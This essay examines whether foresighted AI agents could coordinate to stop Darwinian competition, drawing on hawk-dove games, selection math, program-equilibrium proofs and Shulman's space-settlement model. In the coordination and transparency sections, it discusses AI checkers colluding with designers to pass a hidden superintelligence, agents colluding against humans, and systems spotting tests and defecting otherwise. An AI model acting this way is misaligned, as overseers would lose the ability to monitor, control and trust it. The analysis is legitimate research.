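# Could Foresighted AI Agents Agree to Stop Darwinian Competition?

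## Selection, foresight and what suspending competition would mean

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when some heritable types multiply or persist more than others. It requires no planner, and the organisms it shapes can neither foresee it nor agree to resist it. Matt Ridley's *The Origins of Virtue* gives the example of tropical rainforest trees, which put most of their energy into growing upwards instead of reproducing because a short tree would sit in its neighbours' shade. Every tree would be better off if they could all agree to stop at ten feet, but trees can't make agreements, so they keep growing tall.

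Capable AI agents might be in a different position. A foresighted agent, meaning one that can predict how selection will act on it and its successors and choose accordingly, could notice that competition was about to eliminate something it valued and talk to its rivals. Together they might refuse a race to the bottom, a competition in which each party gives up something it values to keep pace and all end up worse off than under an available agreement. They might also limit how many copies of themselves they make. People who have thought hard about this disagree on whether such agents could reach these agreements and whether the agreements would last.

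### The conspiracy of doves

The biologist Richard Dawkins put the difficulty into numbers in the fifth chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), with a game that he took from John Maynard Smith. Animals meet in pairs and contest some resource. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers a serious injury. A dove only postures, and runs away if the other animal attacks. A win is worth 50 points and a loss nothing, a serious injury costs 100, and a long staring match costs each participant 10. The points stand for success in leaving genes behind, and Dawkins picked them arbitrarily. They produce these averages:

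| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk scores | −25 | 50 |
| A dove scores | 0 | 15 |

The 15 is the average result for a dove when two doves stare at each other until one gives up. The winner nets 40, the loser loses 10, and each dove wins half the time.

Doves in an all-dove population average 15 points a contest. A mutant hawk in that population meets only doves and gets 50 points each time, so its descendants spread. As hawks spread, they begin to meet each other, and they average −25 in those contests, which is worse than the zero a dove gets by running away. An all-hawk population is therefore unstable too. If hawks make up a share h of the population, a hawk averages 50 − 75h and a dove averages 15 − 15h. These are equal when h is 7/12. At that mix, neither type gains on the other, and every animal averages 6.25 points.

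That is well under half of what each would get if all were doves. Dawkins calls the all-dove arrangement a conspiracy, and argues that benefiting every member does nothing to hold it together. A single defector (a party that breaks the agreement for advantage) gains 35 points a contest. The 7:5 mix lasts despite its low scores because it is "immune to treachery from within". Biologists call such an arrangement evolutionarily stable, meaning that once it prevails, no rare alternative can do better against it.

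Dawkins adds in passing that the best possible conspiracy would have one hawk for every five doves, giving an average payoff of 16⅔, higher than if everyone played dove. But the hawks would average 37.5 each and the doves 12.5, so the doves would do worse than under the all-dove pact unless everyone took turns in the two roles. Agents who could keep any bargain would still have to settle who plays which role.

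Dawkins makes an exception for human beings. People can enter pacts that are not evolutionarily stable, he says, because each of them can see that keeping the rules serves his own long-term interest. His example is a ring of garage owners who fix the price of petrol. Such rings can last for long periods. Every so often an owner is tempted by a quick profit and cuts his price, his neighbours follow, and price cutting spreads across the country. Then the owners' foresight returns and they fix prices again. Dawkins takes this as a warning that even human pacts are always close to collapse, but it could equally show that they can be repaired. The owner who cheated still wants high prices and can change his behaviour next week. A hawk in the game has no interest in restoring a pact and cannot change its behaviour. Much of the later argument about AI depends on whether defectors will resemble garage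 owners or hawks.

### What selection needs, and how fast it works

Suspending selection requires knowing what keeps it going. The usual account comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out his 1978 version, which has three conditions: individuals differ; the differences are to some degree heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others; and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Philosophers have found counterexamples to the exact wording, but variation, inheritance and differences in fitness remain the core of the account. Fitness here means how fast a type multiplies or gains resources relative to its rivals in a given environment.

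None of the listed conditions requires variation to be random, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, declines to add that requirement. He argues that selection can work on variation deliberately aimed in a useful direction, though selection then explains less of the result. He also sees no important theoretical distinction between natural and artificial selection, and points out that preference and choice play a causal role in many cases called "natural". An AI agent that carefully designs its successors is therefore still subject to selection if some designs multiply faster than others. To escape selection, the agent would have to use its foresight to change the conditions that produce it.

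One of Godfrey-Smith's test cases applies especially well to software. Cells of two types always split into two offspring of their own type, but one type has a more efficient metabolism and completes the cycle faster. Both types have the same number of offspring per individual, yet the faster type takes over. If AI agents agreed to make only two copies each but left the timing open, those that copied themselves faster could still take over in the same way.

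The speed of a takeover follows from a short piece of algebra. Suppose two types grow exponentially and do not affect each other. The odds of the first type are its numbers divided by the numbers of the second. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, a study of competing cell lines, gives the derivation: the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line, and the slope is the difference between the two growth rates. Biologists call that slope the selection coefficient, s. With time counted in generations,

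odds after T generations = starting odds × e^(sT).

The same rule applies to each generation. In *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution*, a study of two strains of a bacterium living inside fruit-fly cells, the odds of one strain are multiplied every generation by its fitness relative to the other.

A type that begins as one in a million and has an advantage of 1% a generation takes about 1,400 generations to reach half the population. Its odds must rise from about 0.000001 to 1, so e^(0.01T) must equal a million, where T is the number of generations. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, which makes T about 1,400. The type stays below 1% of the population for roughly the first 920 generations, and after reaching half it needs only about 460 more to reach 99%. Starting rarer gives the incumbents surprisingly little extra time. A type that begins as one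 in a billion is a thousand times rarer, but it reaches half in about 2,100 generations, which is only about 50% longer. With an advantage of 10%, the one-in-a-million type reaches half in about 140 generations.

The number of years those figures represent depends on how long a generation lasts. At 25 years per generation, humans would take 35,000 years to go through 1,400 generations. A program that copied itself once a day would take less than four years.

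The rule assumes that s is constant, but it often changes. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, distinguishes two ways this can happen. First, s can depend on the mix of types, as it does among the hawks, whose advantage is large while they are rare and disappears when they reach 7/12 of the population. Second, s can depend on crowding. If two types grow at different speeds but have the same maximum population, s shrinks towards zero as they approach that maximum. If the faster grower also has a higher maximum, s can stay constant and the takeover continues. The rule also doesn't account for chance. A lone mutant may die before it reproduces, and Chevin notes that the probability of a type eventually taking over can vary widely for the same s. I would treat the 1,400 generations as a rough illustration of how long a small, persistent advantage needs to take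 over.

Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that technology now changes too quickly for the practices best suited to any one stage to become dominant before the next stage arrives. People also live far above subsistence, so they can indulge tastes that bring no competitive advantage, which is why the economist Robin Hanson calls the present a "dream time". Both conditions could end. If technology levels off, the best-suited practices will have time to become dominant. If populations grow to the limit of their resources, the result is Malthusian competition, in which each agent has only enough to subsist and nothing to spare for what it values.

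### What would count as success

From here on, suspending selection means arranging things so that differences in fitness no longer decide which values control the future. This doesn't require ending competition. Assadi, writing about human societies and their successors, calls the outcome to avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Firms competing for customers under deliberately adopted rules do not make a future evolutionary in this sense. Nor does a compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied, provided it is within the range of bargains they might have struck.

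Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than foragers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was hardly a mistake, because nobody chose it. The example suggests that foresight alone isn't enough to stop competition. Foragers were as intelligent as we are, but they had no way to make an agreement that covered everyone, and any single band that rejected farming risked losing its land to one that hadn't.

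Values could also change while selection was suspended. Selection sometimes prevents change, as when it keeps a population at 7/12 hawks, and values can shift with hardly any selection at work. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, thinks the evolutionary pressure on human values today is fairly small, outside cases such as religions that forbid contraception or, like the Shakers, having children at all. Values still shift a good deal from one generation to the next. Such change, whatever its cause, is called value drift. Even a pact that perfectly suspended selection could therefore leave the parties' descendants with values the founders would have hated.

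### Two problems that look like one

In a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that he thinks writers on the subject tend to confuse.

In one of them, competition leaves every party worse off than some available alternative. In an arms race, for example, two states each build a large arsenal because the other is building one, though both would rather have small arsenals and keep the money. Similarly, parties racing to settle the universe might each use up vast resources to get ahead, though all would rather go slower. Dawkins's doves and Ridley's trees are also examples. An agreement would solve the problem, and every party has a reason to seek one, though agreements are hard to make and keep.

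The other problem, which would remain even without that waste, is that some values may be worse equipped to compete. Carlsmith approaches it through the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with any values can copy the most competitive strategy and so suffer no lasting disadvantage. For example, a utilitarian trying to maximize happiness and a machine trying to maximize paperclips both need resources first. The utilitarian can copy everything the machine does until it is time to use those resources.

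Caring about certain things can put an agent at a disadvantage in copying a rival's strategy. An agent that refuses to lie can't copy a strategy built on lying. One that has fragile humans to protect has a weak point that its rival lacks. If the winning strategy involves a great deal of suffering, an agent that minds suffering sacrifices something it values by using it, while an indifferent agent doesn't. Keeping descendants faithful to its values also takes resources, which a rival that doesn't care what its descendants want can put into growth. Carlsmith's hardest case is locust values, his label for valuing growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake.

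Agreement is much less useful when agents want growth for its own sake. A state in an arms race will trade away missiles because it never wanted them for their own sake, but an agent that wants growth as such has no reason to accept a treaty limiting growth unless others can threaten or compensate it. In Dawkins's game, some agents play hawk only because everyone else does, and would readily agree to play dove, while others might just like fighting. The payoffs look identical from outside, so an observer would have to know what the agents wanted to tell the two cases apart.

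Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that coordination can avoid the shared waste. He thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned. He acknowledges that such restraint could turn into tyranny or stagnation. The weakness in his case is that he lists possible disadvantages without measuring any of them. He also concedes that competitiveness may not be a single scale, since A can beat B and B beat C while C beats A. The growth rule partly makes up for the missing measurements, because under it a constant handicap of 1% a generation would eventually eliminate a set of values. But the rule doesn't determine whether real handicaps would be constant.

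### Three levers and four views

Selection on values stops if agents with different values do not arise, or if those differences no longer affect how fast the agents multiply. Would-be reformers therefore have three ways to try to stop it.

Foresighted agents can prevent rival types, which might mean banning the creation of agents with certain values or limiting how large such agents may grow. Assadi suggests that advanced AI could make this easier than it has ever been, because digital error correction can preserve a complicated set of values indefinitely and a system that has drifted can return to an earlier copy. But reducing the number of rivals only delays them. If a rival type has a 1% advantage, cutting its numbers by a factor of a thousand delays it by about 700 generations. Stopping it permanently requires eliminating it entirely or continuing to intervene.

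Foresighted agents can change the payoffs. Dawkins's chapter includes a third kind of animal, the retaliator, which behaves as a dove until something attacks it and then fights like a hawk. Among retaliators everyone averages 15, as in the conspiracy of doves, but a lone hawk gets −25 instead of the 50 it would get among doves. Retaliation therefore enforces the pact, but this enforcement can gradually weaken. While there are no hawks, a plain dove does as well as a retaliator, so doves can accumulate by chance. With Dawkins's point values, a hawk can invade again once retaliators fall below 7/15 of the population. Defensive advantage, a condition in which holding resources is much easier than seizing them, would change the payoffs without any pact, since a community could then protect its resources and live as it liked.

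The last lever is to make competitive behaviour independent of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Samir Okasha's condition that a trait evolves by selection only if parents who leave more offspring also tend to leave offspring with more of that trait. If agents compete equally hard and equally well whatever their values, success is not correlated with values, and the mix of values stays the same without anyone having to agree to anything. But this does not reduce the waste from competition. A population in which everyone sensibly plays hawk may keep its values forever while getting an average payoff of −25.

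There are four views about which of these could work. The most hopeful is that capable agents will be able to agree not to race, because they will bargain better than people do and will be able to make promises that others can check. The second is that patient agents need no agreement, because they can compete without losing their values. Tomasik summarises this argument from Carl Shulman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who reason that an altruist who cares about the distant future has as much reason as any egoist to gather resources and defend them now. Tomasik himself finds this plausible enough to expect that some altruism will survive, though as a minority value. The third view, held by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably stop the race. The fourth, which the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks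 has argued, opposes the other three. It holds that selection will return through defectors and through newcomers who never joined the agreement because they arrived from outside or did not yet exist.

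## The case that capable agents can agree not to race

The most hopeful of the four views starts from the waste that racing causes. If the parties could stop, they could divide what they saved so that each was better off. People often fail to stop because they misjudge the situation or can't trust each other. More capable agents should misjudge it less often, and they may have ways of earning trust that people lack. Carlsmith is optimistic about wasteful races partly because nobody wants the waste.

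Assadi gives the First World War as an example of misjudgement. He suggests that the German, Russian and Austrian leaders thought they were entering a limited conflict like the Franco-Prussian War, and might have held back if they had foreseen a total war. Technology could in principle help people foresee consequences, handle complicated negotiations and keep their tempers. Since bargaining well is generally an advantage, he expects, at least weakly, that it will.

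In *AGI Ruin*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) goes much further: "Any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". He means this as a warning to people who hope to keep AIs in check by setting them against each other. In his example, two AIs with no goal in common still find a bargain. One secretly wants staples and designs nanotechnology, and the other secretly wants paperclips and has the job of checking the designs. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that let its designs through. Or it could hide the code for a new superintelligence in a design, and the checker could see that this superintelligence would divide the universe between them.

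Yudkowsky asserts that such bargains are possible but does not explain in detail how they would work. Game theorists and logicians have developed several mechanisms, which are the main reason to take the hopeful view seriously.

### One round of a race

Suppose two agents must each decide, once and at the same moment, whether to hold back or to race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which holding back is called cooperating and racing is called defecting. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs:

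| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that cooperates scores | 2 | −1 |
| Agent that defects scores | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the other agent does, defecting scores one point more than cooperating. So both defect and score 0, when each would have scored 2 if both had cooperated. Greater intelligence doesn't help by itself, because a more intelligent agent only sees more clearly that defecting scores higher.

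An old argument holds that greater capability should help agents cooperate. If two players are equally rational and in the same situation, they will reach the same decision, so each should cooperate because the other will too. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality", and whether it is sound remains controversial. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) gave the players a more definite basis for cooperation by letting each read the other's source code before moving.

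### Programs that read each other

In this version of the game, each player submits a program that reads its opponent's code and then chooses a move. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program, later called CliqueBot, that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

Two CliqueBots score 2 each. A player who replaces his CliqueBot with any other program will face a defector and score 0 at best. A lone defector loses 2 points here because its opponent reads its code and responds, whereas a lone hawk in Dawkins's all-dove population gained 35 points a contest because the doves behaved the same way whatever they met. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of arrangement a program equilibrium, meaning a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different one.

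CliqueBot's weakness is that it relies on an exact match between its own code and the other program's. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, points out that a tiny irrelevant change to the code, such as an added comment, is enough to make the two versions defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues say that a world of such programs would be like an all-out war between incompatible cliques. Two AI companies whose agents used this rule would end up racing even if both agents wanted peace, and one company's agents might end up racing against their own updated versions. Giving each program a list of approved partners helps a little, but someone must draw up the list in advance.

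### Cooperation by proof

An agent's outcome depends on how its opponent behaves, and differently written programs can behave identically. Barasz and colleagues therefore study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the formal system it uses proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

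It is much less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, which is waiting for a proof about the first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95% guessed that the search would run out and both programs would defect. In fact both cooperate. The argument goes like this:

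1. If a proof exists that the second program cooperates, the first program will find it and cooperate. The same holds with the programs swapped.
2. So if a proof exists that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
3. Step 2 follows from reading the code, so the formal system in which the programs search can prove step 2 for itself.
4. Löb's theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, covers this case. Whenever such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", the system can also prove the statement.
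5. The system therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each finds the proof it was looking for, and cooperates.

Step 4 is valid, though it looks like cheating. It uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that the sentence has one. Combining this with the sentence gives a proof that both programs cooperate, so by step 2 they do. This shows that if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what the sentence claims. The reasoning is therefore a proof of the sentence, so both programs cooperate.

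FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different formal system. That makes it a far better model than CliqueBot of agents with different makers.

The result depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. Critch and colleagues compare their version of FairBot, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, with a more trusting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Two copies of the trusting program nevertheless defect against each other, because the same circular argument now produces a proof of defection. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved that when the two programs meet, this version of FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates, which leaves the trusting program with −1.

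A real program can't search forever. Critch showed that two FairBots with a limit on the length of proofs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, invites mathematicians to solve the open problem of how high it must be. Searching through every possible proof in alphabetical order is also slow, because the time it takes grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues answer that if both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Agents negotiating a treaty could bring the proof with them, and checking it would be much easier than finding it.

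Critch and colleagues imagine human institutions doing something similar with a "cooperative affidavit". Two organisations inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, and each finds that the other will cooperate once it knows its partner will. They then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Nothing enforces the statement, but signing it gives each organisation the knowledge it needs to cooperate under its existing policy.

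### Cooperation by simulation

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that proving things about an opponent may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. It might be easier to run the opponent and see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, the first program would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither would ever move.

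Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates with some small probability, say 5%, without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies the resulting move. When two such programs play each other, each layer of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last. The chain averages 20 runs and exceeds 100 only about 0.6% of the time. The innermost program cooperates and each layer above copies that move, so the real move is also to cooperate.

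The drawback is that a program that always defects will meet cooperation 5% of the time. With the payoffs above, it will score 0.15 on average, compared with 2 if it had cooperated. A subtler program would cooperate in simulations and defect only in the real game, but it would need some way to tell them apart.

Larger groups are harder because the simulations multiply. With two opponents to simulate, each run starts 1.9 more on average. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, avoids this but creates a new problem. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the first player must punish whichever of the other two defects. If it sees the second player defect in a simulation, it can't tell whether that player is cheating or punishing the third for cheating. They solve this by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers. Each program can then control how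 many layers of simulation it runs and look back over a longer history of moves. With shared random numbers, such programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player strictly more than the others could hold it down to, but without them, some of these outcomes can't be sustained. A pact among many agents might therefore need some shared infrastructure, even if it doesn't need a central authority.

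### Merged goals, enforcers and escrow

Rivals could also merge into a single agent. Suppose two equally strong rivals control 100 units of resources between them. A war would destroy 40 units and give each an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each expects 30 on average. They could instead build a successor together, give it all their resources, and have it spend 50 units on each one's goals. Any division that gives each more than 30 units is better for both than war, so they have a wide range of possible bargains.

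The successor's goal would need careful wording. If the rivals told it to make as many paperclips and staples as possible, counting them equally, and a staple took 1% less metal, it would make nothing but staples. They would have to specify how much of the resources went to each product. A merger is attractive because it leaves no separate paperclip agent that has an army and might later change its mind. But each rival would have to verify that the successor had the agreed goal, and that the other had handed over everything and hadn't kept a copy of itself in reserve. If every agent joined, the result would be hard to distinguish from Bostrom's singleton.

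Rivals who want to stay separate could build something more limited, such as the "treaty bots" that Assadi discusses. These robots, an idea from Bostrom and Shulman, are built jointly by adversaries to enforce an agreement on their makers. But one side may sabotage the joint project. As evidence, Assadi cites the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write programs that look innocent to expert readers but contain malicious code. That year's task was a program for verifying nuclear disarmament. It was supposed to output "yes" if an object's measurements sufficiently matched those of a real nuclear weapon, so that a country could get credit for dismantling it. The winning entry changed the number of bytes under analysis, so that an object with a tiny amount of fissile material could pass as a weapon. A language designed for formal proofs of correctness might have stopped that trick, but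 the two sides could still misinterpret a program they had written together.

Escrow requires less engineering. Jon Hovi and his collaborators proposed that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they break it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting gains exactly one point whatever the other agent does, so a deposit worth more than one point makes cooperating the better choice. With a deposit of 1.5, a defector scores 1.5 against a cooperator and −1.5 against another defector, while a cooperator scores 2 and −1. Someone still has to detect the breach and hold the money. Decentralised cryptographic escrow already exists, though Assadi notes that its typical users are criminals, such as ransomware gangs. Escrow also will not deter an agent that expects to gain control of everything, including the escrow account, by breaking the agreement.

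### Why rational parties still fight

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states go to war when both sides could avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing in advance to the likely result. Two of the obstacles he identified, private information and the inability to make binding promises, would also apply to AI agents.

Each side may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't. In the example above, suppose each rival privately believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 42 units from a war, so both still prefer an even split. But if war would destroy only 10 units, each expects 63, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both. The less a war would destroy, the less mutual overconfidence it takes to prevent a deal. An AI agent that thought it could take over a rival's computers intact would expect a war to destroy little.

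Openness would help, but it can be dangerous. If the United States tried to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, for example, it might make them easier to destroy. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day help with such problems. AI agents might also be able to show each other their intentions in ways people can't. But he adds that technology might equally well improve deception, and he thinks extreme confidence on this question is inappropriate.

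The other obstacle remains even when both sides know everything. Assadi describes two countries that agree the first would win a war 60% of the time. They could give the first country 60% of the disputed resources and skip the war, but those resources would make it stronger. Suppose again that there are 100 units at stake and war would destroy 40. The weaker country expects 24 units from fighting now. If the settlement raises its rival's chance of winning to 75%, the weaker country will expect only 15 from fighting later, and the rival can demand the rest. If the weaker country foresees this, it is better off fighting now.

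Foresight makes this problem worse, since a less far-sighted country might have accepted the 40 units. The hopeful view therefore depends on binding commitments as well as intelligence, and the mechanisms above are meant to provide those commitments. A program that will run exactly as written can't make new demands next year, and neither can a rival that has merged into a joint successor.

Whether agents settle also depends on their goals. Most people would much rather have a certain 50 units of wealth than a coin flip for 100, because extra wealth is worth less to them the more they have. Assadi considers the argument that growing wealth will therefore make conflict less attractive, and points out that it relies on a fact about human psychology that may not last. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values the hundredth unit as much as the first, so its only reason to settle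 is that war would waste resources.

### Can anyone read a neural network?

In the program games, each player can see the code its opponent will run. Assadi doubts that this will hold for advanced AI. He argues that if such systems resemble larger versions of today's neural networks, they may be no better at understanding their own code, or modifying it at will, than we are with our brains. Yudkowsky describes neural networks as inscrutable and criticises attempts to understand them from the inside. His claim about coordination therefore depends on superhuman agents being able to understand such systems, which people have mostly failed to do.

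One reply, which Assadi mentions in a footnote, is that even if opaque designs are the most efficient, the dominant systems may redesign themselves to be more transparent so that they can coordinate. Critch and colleagues describe an incentive to do so: their proof-seeking program rewards only cooperation that it can verify, so an agent made of "spaghetti code" gets nothing from it, however good its intentions. The agents could also leave their own minds opaque and put the agreement in a small, simple program that both can check. This is the idea behind the treaty bot, and sabotage is again the danger. Simulation can also get around the problem, because an agent can run its opponent without understanding it.

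Perhaps the agents don't need to see each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with eight simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, instead of its opponent's code. The researchers measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities removed. They also varied how cautious the programs were, meaning how likely it had to be that an opponent was worth cooperating with before a program would cooperate.

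Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When programs required 80% confidence, and the probabilities reflected how similarly the programs behaved, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The transparency needed for cooperation fell to 0.14 when programs required only 50% confidence, and rose to full transparency when they required certainty.

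These figures are encouraging, but the programs were tiny and the game was artificial, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between such programs and large neural networks. They also prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing anything its opponent observes, the possible outcomes (leaving aside players who randomise) are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. An agent could learn a great deal about its rival and still be in this position if it couldn't see a hidden instruction to defect on a certain date.

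Tests of behaviour have the same gap. An agent can pass every test and still defect on any input it can distinguish from a test. Duclaux and colleagues connect this with the worry that AI systems may recognise when people are evaluating them. Simulating an agent doesn't help if the agent can tell whether it is in a simulation. A rival can always display one program and run another, so somebody has to inspect the hardware as well as the code.

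The transparency objection is serious, but it applies much more to the near future than to the distant one. Agents that can't read each other's networks today have a reason to build successors that can, and they may do so. This leaves open how much selection will have taken place by then. Experimenters have begun to test whether today's language models cooperate when they can read each other's code.

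### Bad bargains and absent parties

Even perfect transparency doesn't guarantee a good agreement, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium when programs can read each other. If one player submits a program that always defects, no program the other player submits can change that, so the other player does best by defecting too.

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that minimum is 0. For example, the first agent could defect half the time while the second always cooperates, which gives the first 2.5 and the second 0.5. The second agent can't gain by switching programs, because the first agent's program would then defect and leave it with at most 0. An agent might therefore try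 to commit to a greedy program early, so that its rival has to accept the terms. If both agents do this, their demands conflict and both get 0.

One reply is that better equilibria may tend to prevail. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of their eight programs under full transparency, with more successful programs becoming more common. Every run ended in full cooperation, so selection favoured the peaceful outcome. The proof-seeking program often survived alongside two others, including one that cooperates unconditionally. While everyone is cooperating, all three score the same, so nothing stops the unconditional cooperators from becoming more common. A population made up entirely of them would be open to invasion by defectors, the same weakness that Dawkins's retaliators had.

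Another reply, which Levine describes, comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's work on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to the choices and incentives of bargaining agents that are certain not to leave the people or systems that sent them worse off, even if those people or systems can't predict how the bargaining will go. For example, two rivals might agree that if their agents make incompatible demands, the agents will act out the conflict harmlessly and then divide the resources as the real conflict would have. The rivals can agree to this without first agreeing on what is fair. It reduces the damage from a failed bargain, but it doesn't make a lopsided bargain more even.

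An agreement between capable agents may also be very bad for everyone else. Yudkowsky expects that 20 superintelligences would cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't join the agreement. Levine warns that transparent agents could collude against the people they are supposed to serve. Barasz and colleagues designed a program, PrudentBot, that cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally. They consider it an improvement on FairBot, which cooperates with such an opponent and misses the higher payoff from defecting. In these games a program earns cooperation by being able to withhold its own, and humans facing much more capable agents might have nothing useful to withhold.

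For selection, whom the pact covers matters as much as whether it is fair. If twenty agents merge or bind themselves, they can stop racing one another, and differences in fitness among them will no longer decide whose values survive. Someone may still build a twenty-first agent next year that isn't bound by the pact. The members could offer it a share or use some of the resources they saved to keep it small, and they could write such a policy into the pact from the start. But an agent with locust values might refuse any share small enough for the others to offer, and they would then have to contain it for as long as the pact lasted.

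## The case that patient agents can compete and keep their values

The second view is that agents with good values may not need a pact. Such an agent can compete as hard as any other and wait until the competition ends to act on its values. The clearest version of the argument is about settling the universe, where physics allows rough estimates.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start spreading through an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can compete by delaying their work on happiness, which would take resources away from expansion. They can expand at close to the maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies available, and only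 then turn to making people happy.

Their handicap is then the extra data they must carry to store the plan. The fastest colonists would probably be machines that land, build copies of themselves and send the copies onwards. Each would need an AI to run the operation, a great many astronomical observations and a library of technology, which Shulman guesses might fill many exabytes. He suggests that instructions to turn to welfare at the end would add about one part in a billion. That is a gigabyte per exabyte, or roughly a thousand long books of plain text. The engines, factories and shielding could outweigh the memory many times over, so he puts the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is less than four days' travel at nearly the speed of light. Meteorite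 impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would make far more difference.

In an endless universe, even this loss would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones, because the gap would keep growing. But the universe is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster, so only those within some billions of light-years are reachable. Suppose the Eudaimonians start ten light-years ahead of the Locusts in some direction. If they are 1% slower, the Locusts overtake them within 1,000 light-years, a small part of one galaxy. If they are slower by one part in a billion, the Locusts need 10 billion light-years to catch up, by which point there is little left to reach. With Shulman's estimate of one part in a trillion, they need 10 trillion. His estimate could be too low by a factor of several hundred and the Eudaimonians would still get their share.

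A bigger handicap than the weight of the instructions may be that locusts would do almost anything to go slightly faster, such as taking apart whole solar systems to fuel rockets with one chance in ten trillion of reaching the frontier. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed at first, as long as they gained more than they used up. That is most likely early on, when one probe can still have a vast number of descendants. As unclaimed territory runs out, extra speed gains them less, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems they settled.

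Shulman doesn't estimate how much speed the Eudaimonians would lose by turning down boosts that weren't worth the sacrifice. If the total loss were much more than one part in a billion, the Locusts could pull ahead. The best reply is that a patient agent would take lost territory into account, so it would turn down a boost only when little territory depended on it.

The limit on the universe also means that a patient agent's wait will end. In an endless race, an agent that put off spending until the race was over would never spend anything, so it would keep its values but never act on them.

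### What selection rewards

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that evolution doesn't favour self-interest as such, although many people expect competition to leave nothing else. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people will compete for resources before trying to make people happy, because otherwise a rival could fill the universe with copies of himself.

Christiano gives two reasons why history hasn't looked like this. Animals don't work backwards from distant goals, so selection could make them multiply only by giving them immediate wants that happened to have that effect, such as hunger and lust. An animal that wanted something else would have pursued it and left fewer descendants. Similarly, he says, organisations that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want growth only as a means struggle to expand without compromising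 the goals it was meant to serve.

The other reason is that people can't pass on their values intact. Children are "very lossy copies" of their parents. Leaving money to a foundation doesn't solve the problem, because the foundation has to hire staff, and over the years its values drift back towards those of the people available to hire.

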